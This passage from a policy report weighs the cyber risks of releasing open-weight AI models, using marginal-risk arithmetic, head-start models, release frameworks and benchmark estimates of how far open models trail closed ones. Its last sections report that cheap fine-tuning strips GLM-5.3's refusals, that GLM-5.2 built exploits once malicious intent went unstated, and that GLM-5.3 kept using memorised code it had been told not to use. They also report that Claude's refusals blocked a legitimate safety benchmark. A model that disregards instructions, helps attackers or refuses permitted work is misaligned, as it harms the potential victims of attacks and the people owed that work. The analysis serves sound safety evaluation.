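Lambert returned to his claim on 30 October, after developers had disclosed a wave of serious flaws in widely used software later that month. He largely stood by it but was "nervous about it", and reminded readers that he is not a cybersecurity expert. He now expected a forced and expensive change in how the whole industry works with software, and was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for that. He also gave more credit to people in AI safety who had soberly predicted a period of instability. He had objected to stronger language, such as the podcast host Rob Wiblin's warning that Mythos in the hands of criminals would be "an actual disaster".

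Lambert's revised position is closer to his opponents' than the headline suggests. He expects technology companies to have to work much harder to keep people secure, but he does not expect public infrastructure to go down. Whether the first outcome counts as little harm depends on what an estimate includes. One limited to successful attacks would leave out the money a hospital spends on emergency repairs and the weekends its technicians lose. Both belong in marginal risk, but only in part, because closed models also find flaws and some of the repairs would have been necessary anyway.

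In an April essay, Lambert recalled that people feared GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, and that both scares passed. He also admitted that cyber misuse might be a red line, a level of capability beyond which publishing a text model becomes morally grey. He did not say where the line would be, and a method that looks at one release at a time can easily miss it.

### When each release is compared with the last

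OpenAI published its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025 after concluding that it was not substantially more dangerous than models already available. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel objected in Transformer that such a comparison relies on "a moving target". Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba had released models of similar capability without presenting comparable tests. Each new model adds to what is already available, so the next developer compares its own model with a more dangerous baseline.

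The arithmetic is simple. Let H₀ be the expected yearly harm before any of the releases and Hₙ the expected harm after the nth. The marginal risk of the nth release is Hₙ − Hₙ₋₁. Added up over N releases, the intermediate terms cancel:

(H₁ − H₀) + (H₂ − H₁) + … + (H_N − H_{N−1}) = H_N − H₀

A rule that permits any release with a small marginal risk does not limit the total risk. If ten successive releases each raise expected harm by 5 per cent, together they raise it by 63 per cent, even though every developer can truthfully call its own contribution small.

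Simultaneous releases make the problem worse. Suppose two developers are about to publish equally capable models, either of which would raise yearly harm by $40 million. Each developer can put its own marginal risk at nearly zero, because the other's release would cause the harm anyway. Both estimates are correct for the individual decisions, but neither includes the $40 million in yearly harm that the two releases add together.

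Defenders of open weights can reasonably reply that a developer controls only its own release, and that withholding it will not take back weights others have published. Blaming the tenth developer for the whole 63 per cent would hold it responsible for nine decisions it did not make. Defences also improve between releases, so harm may fall even as models get better. If each release adds only a little harm, people can watch the effects and stop before the total becomes large.

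The writer Scott Alexander takes a similar wait-and-see position in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*. He doubts that open weights are sustainable in the long run, but would rather let that become clear over time than spend political capital on a ban now. He estimates that the best closed models are about six months ahead of the best open ones, which gives people that long to notice a danger and prepare. He makes this point about AI systems seizing power, but it applies at least as well to cyberattacks.

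Waiting for evidence of harm works only if the evidence appears before the next few models are released and someone has the power to stop those releases. If the evidence takes a year to appear and developers publish a stronger model every few months, several more sets of weights will be in circulation before anyone acts.

A better baseline would stay the same from one release to the next. Kapoor and colleagues' framework permits this, since it allows comparison with a hypothetical world as well as with the present one. That world could have today's closed models and other attack tools, but no open-weight model above some fixed level of cyber capability. Including today's closed models avoids attributing the harm they cause to open weights. The hypothetical world must also lack whatever defences people have built with open-weight models. If the signatories of the July letter are right about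 how much these defences help, open weights could even have a net benefit.

Governments could then keep a running total and set a limit in advance. If each release added 5 per cent and the limit were 20 per cent, the fourth release would cross it, even though it added the same percentage as the first. Nobody can observe the hypothetical world, so the estimates would be rougher than a comparison of two models on the same test. The limit would also have to apply to every developer, because one that withholds its weights while its rivals publish equivalent ones prevents very little harm.

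## The case for deciding each release by tests and timing

Withholding a model's weights prevents harm only until a rival publishes equivalent ones, which could take a week or two years. Some people would therefore decide each release by what the model can do in tests, how soon others will publish something as capable, and how well defenders have prepared. They don't judge open weights to be good or bad in general. Supporters of this view include Amodei, whose company sells closed models, and Z.ai, which publishes its weights and has helped to write a framework for judging releases one by one.

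### What a delay is worth

Let L be the number of months until somebody else publishes equally capable weights. The argument about timing then goes as follows:

1. If the developer publishes now, attackers and defenders can both use the weights from today.
2. If it does not, both groups get equivalent weights from somebody else in L months.
3. From then on the same capability is public in either case, so the decision mainly affects the L months in between.
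4. Publishing now therefore brings both the harm and the benefit forward by L months.
5. If equivalent weights are already public, L is near zero, and publishing changes little.

For the most advanced closed models, L is roughly the capability lag. For a developer whose model only matches what other open-weight developers are about to release, L may be a few weeks even when the lag is much longer. "Equally capable" also has to account for the cost of running the model. If a new model matched Kimi K3 but ran on a gaming computer, many people who could never have used Kimi K3 could use it, and for them L would not be zero.

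To use invented figures, suppose L is six months and public weights would add $10 million a month to the harm from cyberattacks. Publishing now would add $60 million. If L were two weeks, it would add about $5 million.

The $60 million leaves out the benefits lost by waiting. If hospitals, researchers and small firms would gain $12 million a month from the weights, a six-month delay would cost them $72 million, and publishing now would be better by $12 million. But the calculation also omits any repairs defenders make during the delay. If they use the closed model to make repairs a year earlier than they otherwise would, and these repairs cut the harm by $3 million a month for that year, the delay saves another $36 million and waiting is better by $24 million.

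Nobody knows L in advance. If it is equally likely to be one month or eleven, the average is still six and the expected $60 million doesn't change, but repairs that take four months will be ready in time only if L is eleven. Releasing the weights can also change L, because rivals can build on them and may hurry to release their own. A developer that treats L as fixed may therefore underestimate the effects of its release.

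### Whether defenders can use the time

The policy researcher Helen Toner calls the period before a capability spreads an "adaptation buffer". In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she explains that the cost of training the best model keeps rising, but the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls quickly. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a gaming chip in a couple of years. Stopping the spread for good would take increasingly invasive controls that worked less and less well. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) likewise argued that restriction becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and urged governments to reduce the harm that a given amount of spread would cause.

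Toner supports delaying open releases, provided people use the time. Her suggestions include training the operators of critical infrastructure and getting new AI abilities into widely used defensive software before attackers have them. She admits that progress may be too fast for this to work, especially if several new threats arrive at once.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* gives a formula for the chance that a head start does any good. Selected defenders must put protection in place before skilled attackers find a substitute for the model and before its public release. The probability that they do is

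P = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)),

where μ is the yearly rate at which defenders finish the job, λ is the yearly rate at which attackers find a substitute, and τ is the length of the head start in years. With the paper's illustrative rates, defenders need 4.8 months on average and attackers 12.6, and a six-month head start succeeds about 60 per cent of the time. If defenders needed two years on average and attackers three months, a full year would succeed only 11 per cent of the time. Even an unlimited head start would succeed only one time in nine.

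L can also differ between groups. A rich criminal group might steal weights or buy access through an intermediary within two months, while a volunteer who maintains a small program waits the full six months. Withholding would then delay the volunteer more than the criminals. It would still hold back casual attackers, who have neither money nor contacts, so the best attackers' quick access to a substitute isn't enough to decide whether to withhold the model.

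The same paper compares four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open weights with safeguards came out best in 43.6 per cent of them, a head start for defenders followed by publication in 31.3 per cent, permanently controlled access in 18.3 per cent, and open weights with minimal restrictions in 6.8 per cent. These shares are not probabilities, and they depend on the range of assumptions. The share for controlled access fell to 7.7 per cent with a narrower range and rose to 32.3 per cent with a wider one. The comparison supports the conditional position only in that no policy came out best under every combination.

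*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more definite result by modelling a game between an AI laboratory, a defender and an attacker. The attacker has a shorter route than the defender, who has to find a flaw, write, test and ship a repair, and then wait for users to install it. When both sides received each new model at the same time, moving from GPT-4o to Claude Mythos Preview raised the frequency of attacks from 0.27 to 0.34 and left the defender about as badly off as before. Giving the defender Mythos Preview 24 weeks early returned the frequency to 0.27.

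Those 24 weeks, or 168 days, were the best head start in the main calculation, which modelled two flaws. With one flaw, the best head start was 12 weeks. Landolt and colleagues based each side's speed on estimates by five simulated experts, all run on the same language model, and had no public data on what delay costs a laboratory. The case for some head start is stronger than the case for 24 weeks specifically, since some head start was favoured in at least 80 per cent of their simulations for every pair of models. But their game has only one laboratory, so no rival can publish during the 24 weeks, whereas a real head start cannot last longer than L.

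### Release in tiers

Özcan and colleagues turn the conditional position into a policy that makes openness proportional to demonstrated safety. Developers would have to show that their models are safe, whereas the signatories of the July letter wanted evidence of harm before any restriction. Most models would remain fully open. A frontier model that exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value would have a more restricted release, and some future models might be too dangerous for any form of open release.

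| Form of release | Who receives the weights | What the developer can still control |
|---|---|---|
| Full release | Anyone | Only its own later versions |
| Verified download | Researchers whose credentials it has checked | Who receives a copy, and on what security terms |
| Sandbox | Nobody; researchers use the model in a closed environment | Access, monitoring and withdrawal |

The verified download is modeled on medical databases such as UK Biobank, which give sensitive data only to approved researchers. It is the weakest part of the scheme because a single leak can make the weights public, as happened when Meta tried something similar with LLaMA in 2023. A sandbox avoids that risk but rules out some research that needs the weights themselves. Özcan and colleagues accept that developers would have to pay for and maintain these systems.

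They want government AI safety institutes to develop the thresholds and test methods, because formal international standards take too long. They also call for national teams to track AI-enabled attacks and for more research into safeguards that still work after a model is modified. They do not say what test result would move a model from one tier to the next.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of Z.ai and the AI safety organisation Concordia AI, describes in more detail how a developer should decide. It sorts models into three zones. A developer may publish a green model if the risk stays acceptable even after others have removed its safeguards. The developer should restrict or stage the release of a yellow model, as Z.ai did when it let vetted security partners examine GLM-5.3 before publishing the weights. The developer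 should suspend the release of a red model.

In Tse and colleagues' framework, the boundaries between zones depend on where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do after modification, and how much harm society can absorb. An open-weight model reaches the danger threshold at a lower level of capability than a closed one, because its developer can't rely on monitoring or account bans. An unacceptable model might become acceptable once hospitals have fixed their vulnerable software. However, the framework relies on an overall judgement and includes no figure for society's resilience, so two honest reviewers could put the same model in different zones.

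### Amodei's three measures

In July 2026, US officials were reportedly considering a ban on the use of Chinese open-weight models by American companies. Amodei (2026), in *Our position on open-weights models*, objected that this would do nothing about misuse, since attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He proposed three other measures:

1. The United States should stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and crack down on smuggling.
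2. It should act against industrial-scale distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the outputs of a rival's.
3. All sufficiently capable models, open and closed, should go through mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. (Alignment risks come from a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend.) Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt.

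Amodei aims the first two measures mainly at authoritarian governments, but both would also tend to lengthen L. He says distillation can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier, and many of the companies that distill publish their weights. The third measure addresses misuse directly. He writes that whether open models carry more risk "should emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance".

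In that sentence, Amodei doesn't say how capable a model must be before the duty applies, who would run the tests, or what would happen to a model that failed. After a failed test, a closed-model developer might add filters and then release the model, but an open-weight developer could end up not publishing it at all.

### Weak tests, interested judges and unwilling rivals

Later users may get more out of a model than its testers did. Tse and colleagues concede that ordinary tests, which only examine a model's responses, set a lower bound on its worst behaviour. They want developers to test what a well-resourced attacker could extract by modifying the weights, and to repeat the tests whenever the training, the tools or the form of release changes. Even these tests can't cover techniques that people invent after the weights are published, and Toner warns that such techniques might suddenly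 make existing models much better at hacking. A stricter threshold for open weights provides some margin, but nobody knows how large it should be, and a very large one would amount to a ban.

The people who set thresholds often have something to gain, as did companies on both sides of the dispute over the July letter. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* concludes that a laboratory's preference for releasing or withholding a model is a poor guide to the public interest. *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), by the British law firm Mishcon de Reya, argues that a capability threshold is the right structure but that AI laboratories should not set it alone. Public institutes could reasonably set it instead, but only if governments are willing. Özcan and colleagues noted in 2025 that Britain's institute concentrated on frontier risks, while Singapore's seemed more interested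 in particular applications. In July 2026, Axios reported that the United States still had no detailed safety standards for its own models.

One developer's restraint also achieves little if others publish. In 2025 Anthropic flagged its closed model Opus 4 as potentially high-risk for helping with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, while DeepSeek published an update to R1 that scored higher on general benchmarks. Özcan and colleagues cite the contrast as an example of patchy protection, although general benchmarks do not measure weapons risk. The timing argument already accounts for this objection, because it values restraint at only L months. But L, like marginal risk, can look misleadingly small when two developers are about to publish equivalent models, because each can cite the other's planned release. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that such comparisons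 with competitors can let total risk rise unnoticed.

Common rules would solve that problem if they covered everyone. Amodei says testing would have to be global and include the Chinese government. He thinks this may be possible because China also has reason to fear AI-assisted biological weapons. His reasoning is less convincing for software, because many governments carry out cyberattacks themselves and may not want foreigners to examine what their models can do.

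Finally, delay may favour large firms. Mishcon de Reya points out that a rich laboratory can afford testing more easily than a small open-source team. Amodei's exemption helps teams whose models are weak, but not a small team that builds a strong one. Public funding for tests would help more. Large companies also tend to get early access before small organisations do.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* proposes tying a head start to results, such as tested repairs and support for organisations that could not make them alone. It would reopen the decision if foreign developers published new weights, running costs fell sharply or the promised repairs did not arrive. These conditions would make it harder for a laboratory to extend a delay for commercial reasons, but only if someone outside the laboratory checked them.

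## How far open-weight models trail closed ones in cyber tasks

Any head start defenders get from a closed model ends when somebody publishes an equally capable open-weight model. To estimate how long that takes, testers give an open-weight model a set of cyber tasks, find the earlier closed model that scored about the same, and count the months between the two releases. If an open-weight model from June matches a closed model from February, the capability lag is four months. Most estimates from 2026 fall between four and seven months, but they come from quite different tests.

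### What the tests measure

A short skill task tests one thing a security specialist might have to do, such as finding a flaw in a web application or working out what a program does without seeing its source code. AISI has 96 of these tasks and uses 70 for comparisons with older models. It sorts the 70 by the experience a person would need: 18 require a technical background but little security knowledge, 25 require one to three years in the field, 19 require three to ten years, and 8 require more than ten. Other short tasks are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver proves success by retrieving a hidden piece of text.

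CyberGym gives a model some code and scores it on finding security flaws and showing that they are real, according to the Reuters journalists Baptista and Chen. The flaws are already known, so a high score doesn't show that a model can discover new ones. Blanco argues that CyberGym measures something other than finding a vulnerability, and cites a result from the benchmark's own paper, in which a search for new flaws produced 759 crashes. People checked the crashes by hand and confirmed nine previously unknown flaws, or about one for every 84 crashes.

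ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, tests how well a model can exploit flaws that have already been found. It uses 41 flaws from after 2023 in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the fix, and must build the most powerful attack it can. It can earn up to 16 points per flaw, with partial credit starting at a crash. Full marks require arbitrary code execution, the ability to make the target run any code the attacker chooses. A model can therefore earn a third of the points without completing any attack.

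"The Last Ones" is AISI's best-known cyber range, a simulated corporate network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. The model starts with access to the network and has to plan the rest. Each step depends on the earlier ones, so if a model gets stuck at step 12, the result doesn't show whether it could have done step 20.

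### GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Kimi K3

In 2026, Lyptus Research made an early estimate of the gap using 291 tasks. It measured each model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks the model can complete, based on how long they would take a human. The Decoder reports that the time horizon of the best models had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, and that open models trailed closed ones by about 5.7 months. These figures imply that the best open model could complete tasks about half as long as the best closed model could.

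In July, AISI published its first public analysis of the gap. It gave each model five attempts at each of the 70 short tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, closed models released four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

Both open-weight models did worse on the cyber range "The Last Ones", where AISI averaged ten runs per model. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 but then stalled, finishing roughly level with Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI's overall estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag is for GLM-5.2. V4-Pro was further behind on the range, falling short even of Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older. AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than short tasks.

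AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the gap seems to have narrowed. But the newer figure depends on two models that AISI chose as candidates for the best open-weight model at the time, so one strong release from Z.ai could account for much of the change. AISI also thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models, because it made no special effort to get their best performance.

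The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, reached a similar result by another method. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) puts the model's cyber capabilities level with those of Opus 4.6, which again means a lag of four months. CAISI combined several benchmarks using item response theory, a statistical method that psychologists developed for exams. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the chance of success is

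p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ))).

CAISI then chooses the abilities and difficulties that best fit the actual results. On the scale it uses for its charts, an extra 400 points of ability multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If a model has an even chance at some task, a model 400 points better would solve it about 91 per cent of the time. The method can compare models that didn't all attempt the same tasks, but it reduces each model to a single ability. CAISI's scores on its two main cyber benchmarks illustrate what that leaves out. (CTF-Archive consists of difficult capture-the-flag challenges, and all figures are percentages.)

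| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open) | 21.4 | 39.3 |
| Opus 4.8 (closed) | 38.1 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5.5 (closed) | 40.7 | 70.5 |
| Mythos Preview (closed) | 57.2 | 65.6 |

GPT-5.5 was the best model on CTF-Archive, a set of capture-the-flag challenges, but Mythos Preview scored far higher than it on ExploitBench. GLM-5.2 earned 81 per cent of Opus 4.8's score on CTF-Archive but only 56 per cent on ExploitBench.

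The same unevenness explains why, that summer, Sivesind (2026) reported in *Alert* that GLM-5.2 had matched Mythos at finding bugs. The report relied partly on a test of flaw detection by the security company Semgrep, in which GLM-5.2 performed in roughly the same range as Claude. But GLM-5.2 scored well under half as much as Mythos Preview at turning flaws into attacks.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, did better than GLM-5.2 but worse than the most capable closed models in joint tests by AISI and CAISI (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). It scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, against 24 per cent for GLM-5.2. But it achieved arbitrary code execution on none of the 41 flaws, while the most capable closed models did so on 20 on average. On "The Last Ones", it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most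 capable American models.

Kimi K3 also completed the whole range in one run out of ten. Four publicly released closed models had already completed it, the best two in six and seven runs out of ten. Ten runs are too few to estimate these rates precisely. One success in ten is consistent with a true success rate from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval). UK AISI and CAISI could run only some of their tests because of how Kimi K3 was hosted, and they did not convert the results into a lag in months.

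### GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and published the weights about two weeks later. It had trained the model specifically to find vulnerabilities, by letting it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai's own results compare it with Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, and Baptista and Chen give the figures:

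| Test | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| Attack-development tasks completed in two hours | 105 | 181 |
| Attack-development tasks completed in six hours | 130 | 247 |

GLM-5.3 did not trail closed models on CyberGym, but it was well behind on the other tests, where extra time also helped it less. Between the second and sixth hours, it completed 25 more tasks, while Mythos 5 completed 66 more.

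One possible reason is that the best models are running out of room to improve on CyberGym. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes the same problem in April, when many of the benchmarks used to compare Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 were close to their maximum scores. Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits, but this became clear only when harder tests such as ExploitBench appeared.

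Fasano and colleagues instead compare GLM-5.3 with the older Mythos Preview, and treat the two as similarly capable at building complete attacks. Judging by when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, the lag in this one ability was just over four months.

Japan's AI Safety Institute reported on 2 October that advanced exploit-building had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. It based this on GLM-5.2, but four weeks later it published much stronger results for GLM-5.3. *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that GLM-5.3 averaged 8.34 out of 16 points on ExploitBench, compared with 3.37 for GLM-5.2 and 5.22 for Opus 4.8. GLM-5.3 reached the benchmark's highest tier on eight of the 41 flaws, while Opus 4.8 did so on one and GLM-5.2 on none. On seven of those eight, GLM-5.3 achieved arbitrary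 code execution. The institute ran the submitted code to confirm that the attacks worked.

*Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on longer tasks, using 13 multi-stage attack scenarios based on real incidents. The model had to choose its own route, coordinate interdependent steps and recover from mistakes. It completed each of three scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Irregular had seen closed models begin the same progression eight months before GLM-5.3, with GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

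Epoch AI combines cyber benchmarks into a single index. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that GLM-5.3 scored highest among open-weight models and matched the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. Six to seven months before August is January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which seems hard to reconcile with the company's own comparison. But an index covers many kinds of task, so a model can be close to Mythos Preview at building exploits and further behind at other tasks.

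Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also tracks the lag across all subjects, which it estimated at four months in May 2026. Open-weight models may therefore be further behind in cyber tasks than in general, but Epoch AI made the two estimates at different times, and the best open-weight model changed in between.

### The lags side by side

| Evaluation | Open-weight model | Closed model or level it matched | Lag |
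|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, internal tests in 2025 | Models from January to September 2025 | Frontier at the time | 6 to 10 months |
| Lyptus Research | Open models generally | Closed models generally | 5.7 months |
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| AISI, short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, ranges | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
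| AISI, ranges | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Below Sonnet 4.5 | Over 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Fasano and colleagues | GLM-5.3 | Mythos Preview, in building complete attacks | Just over 4 months, from announcement dates |
| Irregular, attack scenarios | GLM-5.3 | Progression that began with GPT-5.2 | Up to 8 months, from release dates |
| Lee and Barry | GLM-5.3 | Frontier on a combined index | 6 to 7 months |

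These figures are approximate. Laboratories release major closed models every month or two, so an open-weight model often scores between two of them, and the tester has to decide which is the better match. A different choice can change the estimated lag by two months. The table is also weak evidence of a trend. AISI estimated a lag of four months for GLM-5.2 and Epoch AI estimated six to seven for GLM-5.3, but the two organisations used different tasks, so the higher figure may not mean that the gap widened over the summer.

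### Why the estimates differ

The choice of tasks probably affects the estimated lag most. In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short tasks and almost seven on cyber ranges. Unlike short tasks, which each need one skill briefly, ranges need many skills and a plan that still works after setbacks. If open-weight developers find it easier to teach separate skills than long-term planning, estimates based on short tasks will show a shorter lag.

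Results also depend on the test harness, the software that passes tasks and tools to the model. When Japan's AI Safety Institute first tested Z.ai's new model, GLM-5.3, it averaged 0.61 points out of 16, far below its predecessor. The institute found from the records that the model had submitted nothing for scoring on 32 of the 41 flaws. After the institute changed three settings that affected how the model's earlier reasoning was fed back to it, the average rose to 8.34. A tester who had not checked the records could have wrongly reported that the model was harmless.

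Testers' results differ by smaller amounts even when nothing has obviously gone wrong. The scores below are all from the ExploitBench benchmark, as percentages of the available points.

| Tester | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's institute, first settings | 17.5 | 3.8 | 32.6 |
| Japan's institute, corrected settings | 21.0 | 52.1 | Not retested |
| CAISI, July | 21.4 | | 38.1 |
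| UK AISI and CAISI, July | 24 | | |
| Z.ai | | 54.4 | |
| CAISI, September | | About 61 | |

CAISI's September figure is the highest partly because CAISI gave GLM-5.3 three attempts at each flaw and kept the best, while the Japanese institute allowed one, as 日本時事新聞 explains. The institute's comparison is also slightly unfair to Opus 4.8, because the institute retested only the two GLM models after correcting the settings. The correction raised GLM-5.2's score by a fifth, but a similar gain for Opus 4.8 would still have left it well behind GLM-5.3.

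Token budgets can matter even more. Lyptus Research found that GPT-5.3 Codex's time horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 with a budget of ten million tokens instead of two million, according to The Decoder. If time horizons double every 5.7 months, that increase equals about ten months of progress, which is longer than most estimates of the lag between open-weight and closed models.

Giving both models a larger token budget does not necessarily change the lag. AISI repeated its short tasks with 50 million tokens each, 20 times the original limit, and the open-weight models still matched the same closed ones as before. But an attacker with a fixed sum to spend can run a cheaper open-weight model for longer, which may make up some of the difference.

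Memorised code is a problem for any test that uses public software. Irregular planted flaws in open-source code, asked GLM-5.3 to find them, and reviewed how it had succeeded. Pogorelec reports that code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80 per cent of the successful runs examined. Sometimes it provided an early clue, and sometimes it only supported a conclusion the model had already reached. In separate tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced memorised code even when Irregular explicitly banned its use. Cutting off internet access does not prevent this, because the model learned the code during training.

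Irregular had seen the same behaviour in closed models, so it isn't clear that memorisation inflates open-weight models' scores more. But a newer model may well have seen more of the relevant code and discussion, which could shrink the measured lag. Memorising old code is little help in attacking software the model has never seen, but it is a real help in exploiting known flaws on unpatched machines.

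Ranges, by contrast, are usually easier than real networks. "The Last Ones" has a deliberately built route through it and no defenders. ExploitBench is also simplified. Japan's AI Safety Institute points out that it tests V8 without the sandbox and other protections of a complete browser, so success does not mean control of someone's computer. GLM-5.3 did get through a complete browser in Epoch AI's Firefox experiment, but that result covers only one product and could not have been inferred from a V8 score.

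These simplifications apply to both open and closed models, so they affect estimates of what a model can do more than estimates of the lag between the two. They could still distort the lag if defenders would stop one kind of model more often. For example, a model that needs many clumsy attempts to reach its goal can do well on a test range with no alarms but would do badly on a network where the first few attempts alert a defender.

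An open-weight model's failure in a test is weak evidence that it is safe, because users can change the tools, the instructions and the model itself. The Japanese institute therefore warns against concluding that a model lacks an ability because one set-up failed to reveal it. Its own first result for GLM-5.3 is an example.

### Why months of lag do not measure harm

The lag is the time between a closed model first reaching a level of performance and an open-weight model matching it. It doesn't measure how much better closed models have become since. In July 2026, GLM-5.2 was only four months behind by this measure, because it matched a closed model released four months before it. But Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in the meantime, and that model scored 2.7 times as high as GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench. After a sudden jump at the frontier, the difference in ability can be large even if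 the lag is short. When progress slows, a long lag can separate two models that are almost equally good.

Testers also compare open-weight models with closed ones that most attackers can't use. Anthropic gives Mythos only to vetted organisations, and CAISI tested closed models with their safeguards switched off. This is the right way to measure what the models can do, but marginal risk depends on what attackers already have. In the Japanese results, GLM-5.3 did better than Opus 4.8, a closed model on general release. For an attacker who has no access to Mythos and would be caught misusing other closed services, the best open-weight model could be an improvement on what they already have, even though it trails the frontier by half a year.

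Many attacks do not require a frontier model. A small firm that hasn't updated its software for two years may be vulnerable to attackers using any model above a fairly modest level. Once open-weight models reach that level, their lag behind closed models no longer protects the firm. A bank with a good security team might be in danger only from the newest models, so a six-month lag would protect it for six months.

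Harm will not necessarily rise as soon as an open-weight model reaches some milestone. Saxe argues that no single task holds criminals back. If so, a small improvement across several tasks could matter more than a large one in exploit-building, and a benchmark that isolates one skill would not measure that broader improvement.

A difference in reliability matters more when a failed attempt gets the attacker shut out. At face value, the success rates on "The Last Ones" are 10 per cent for Kimi K3 and 70 per cent for the best closed model. An attacker who can try ten times without being noticed will succeed at least once about 65 per cent of the time with Kimi K3, and almost always with the closed model. If the victim notices the first failure and shuts the attacker out, the chances are only 10 per cent and 70 per cent. Most of the protection against the open-weight model in that case comes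 from the people monitoring the network.

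## How much the safeguards on closed models prevent

In several of the tests where closed models outperformed open-weight ones, the closed models' filters were switched off. Most attackers can only use closed models through a service that refuses some requests, keeps records and can close their accounts. How much an open-weight release helps them therefore depends on how often those safeguards would have stopped them.

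### Safeguards inside and outside the weights

Refusal training adjusts the same weights that store everything else a model has learned, so anyone who can change the weights can change the refusals. Deployment safeguards such as filters run on the developer's computers, so they don't apply to a private copy running elsewhere.

A developer can publish a filter along with the weights. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, call such tools valuable but point out that anyone who runs the model can trivially disable them. Such filters are useful mainly to an honest host who wants to keep criminals off a service.

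Z.ai used both kinds of safeguard for GLM-5.3. According to Baptista and Chen, it screened risky requests, monitored the model's work and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the training still applies once someone downloads the weights. Z.ai had delayed releasing the weights by two weeks to strengthen its controls, but Vonk (2026) notes in *Open weights, no brakes* that modified versions were online within days of the release.

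Fasano and colleagues measured the effects of such a modification on GLM-5.3. The original model refused more than 90 per cent of clearly harmful requests, while their altered copy refused between 2 and 12 per cent and did no worse on science questions. The computing cost about $4,400, and they estimate that an experienced team would spend about $1,200.

Only one person has to pay the $4,400 to remove the safeguard. If 1,000 people download the altered copy, the cost averages $4.40 per person. Even if removal were ten times as expensive, the average would be only $44. Refusal training in an open-weight model therefore has to deter the best-funded person willing to share the result, which is much harder than deterring a typical user.

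### What testers measured

AISI found that safeguards left its tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro "largely unimpeded". V4-Pro occasionally refused tasks, usually ones that involved working out what a program does without its source code, but AISI still got its results.

In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests whose malicious purpose was explicit. It went on refusing when CAISI tried publicly known jailbreaks, and the answers it did give tended to become less detailed. But it never refused during ten tasks that stated no malicious purpose and involved developing a working exploit over as many as 300 turns. The model seems to have learned to recognise stated malicious intent rather than dangerous work. Attackers have no reason to state their intent, so the high refusal rate on the 30 requests gives little assurance that the model would refuse to help them.

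Refusal training also differs among developers who publish weights. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models that CAISI tested, though much more often than the American ones. CAISI ran the American models with all the safeguards the public gets and GLM-5.2 with only those in its weights. That is the right comparison for predicting what an attacker would encounter, but it can't show which company's refusal training is better.

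The nonprofit SaferAI found a starker difference, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive cyber and dual-use biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark. SaferAI had a legitimate reason to run that benchmark, so the safeguard also blocked legitimate work. The unfinished benchmark also does not measure how well Claude's refusals would hold up against someone determined to get past them.

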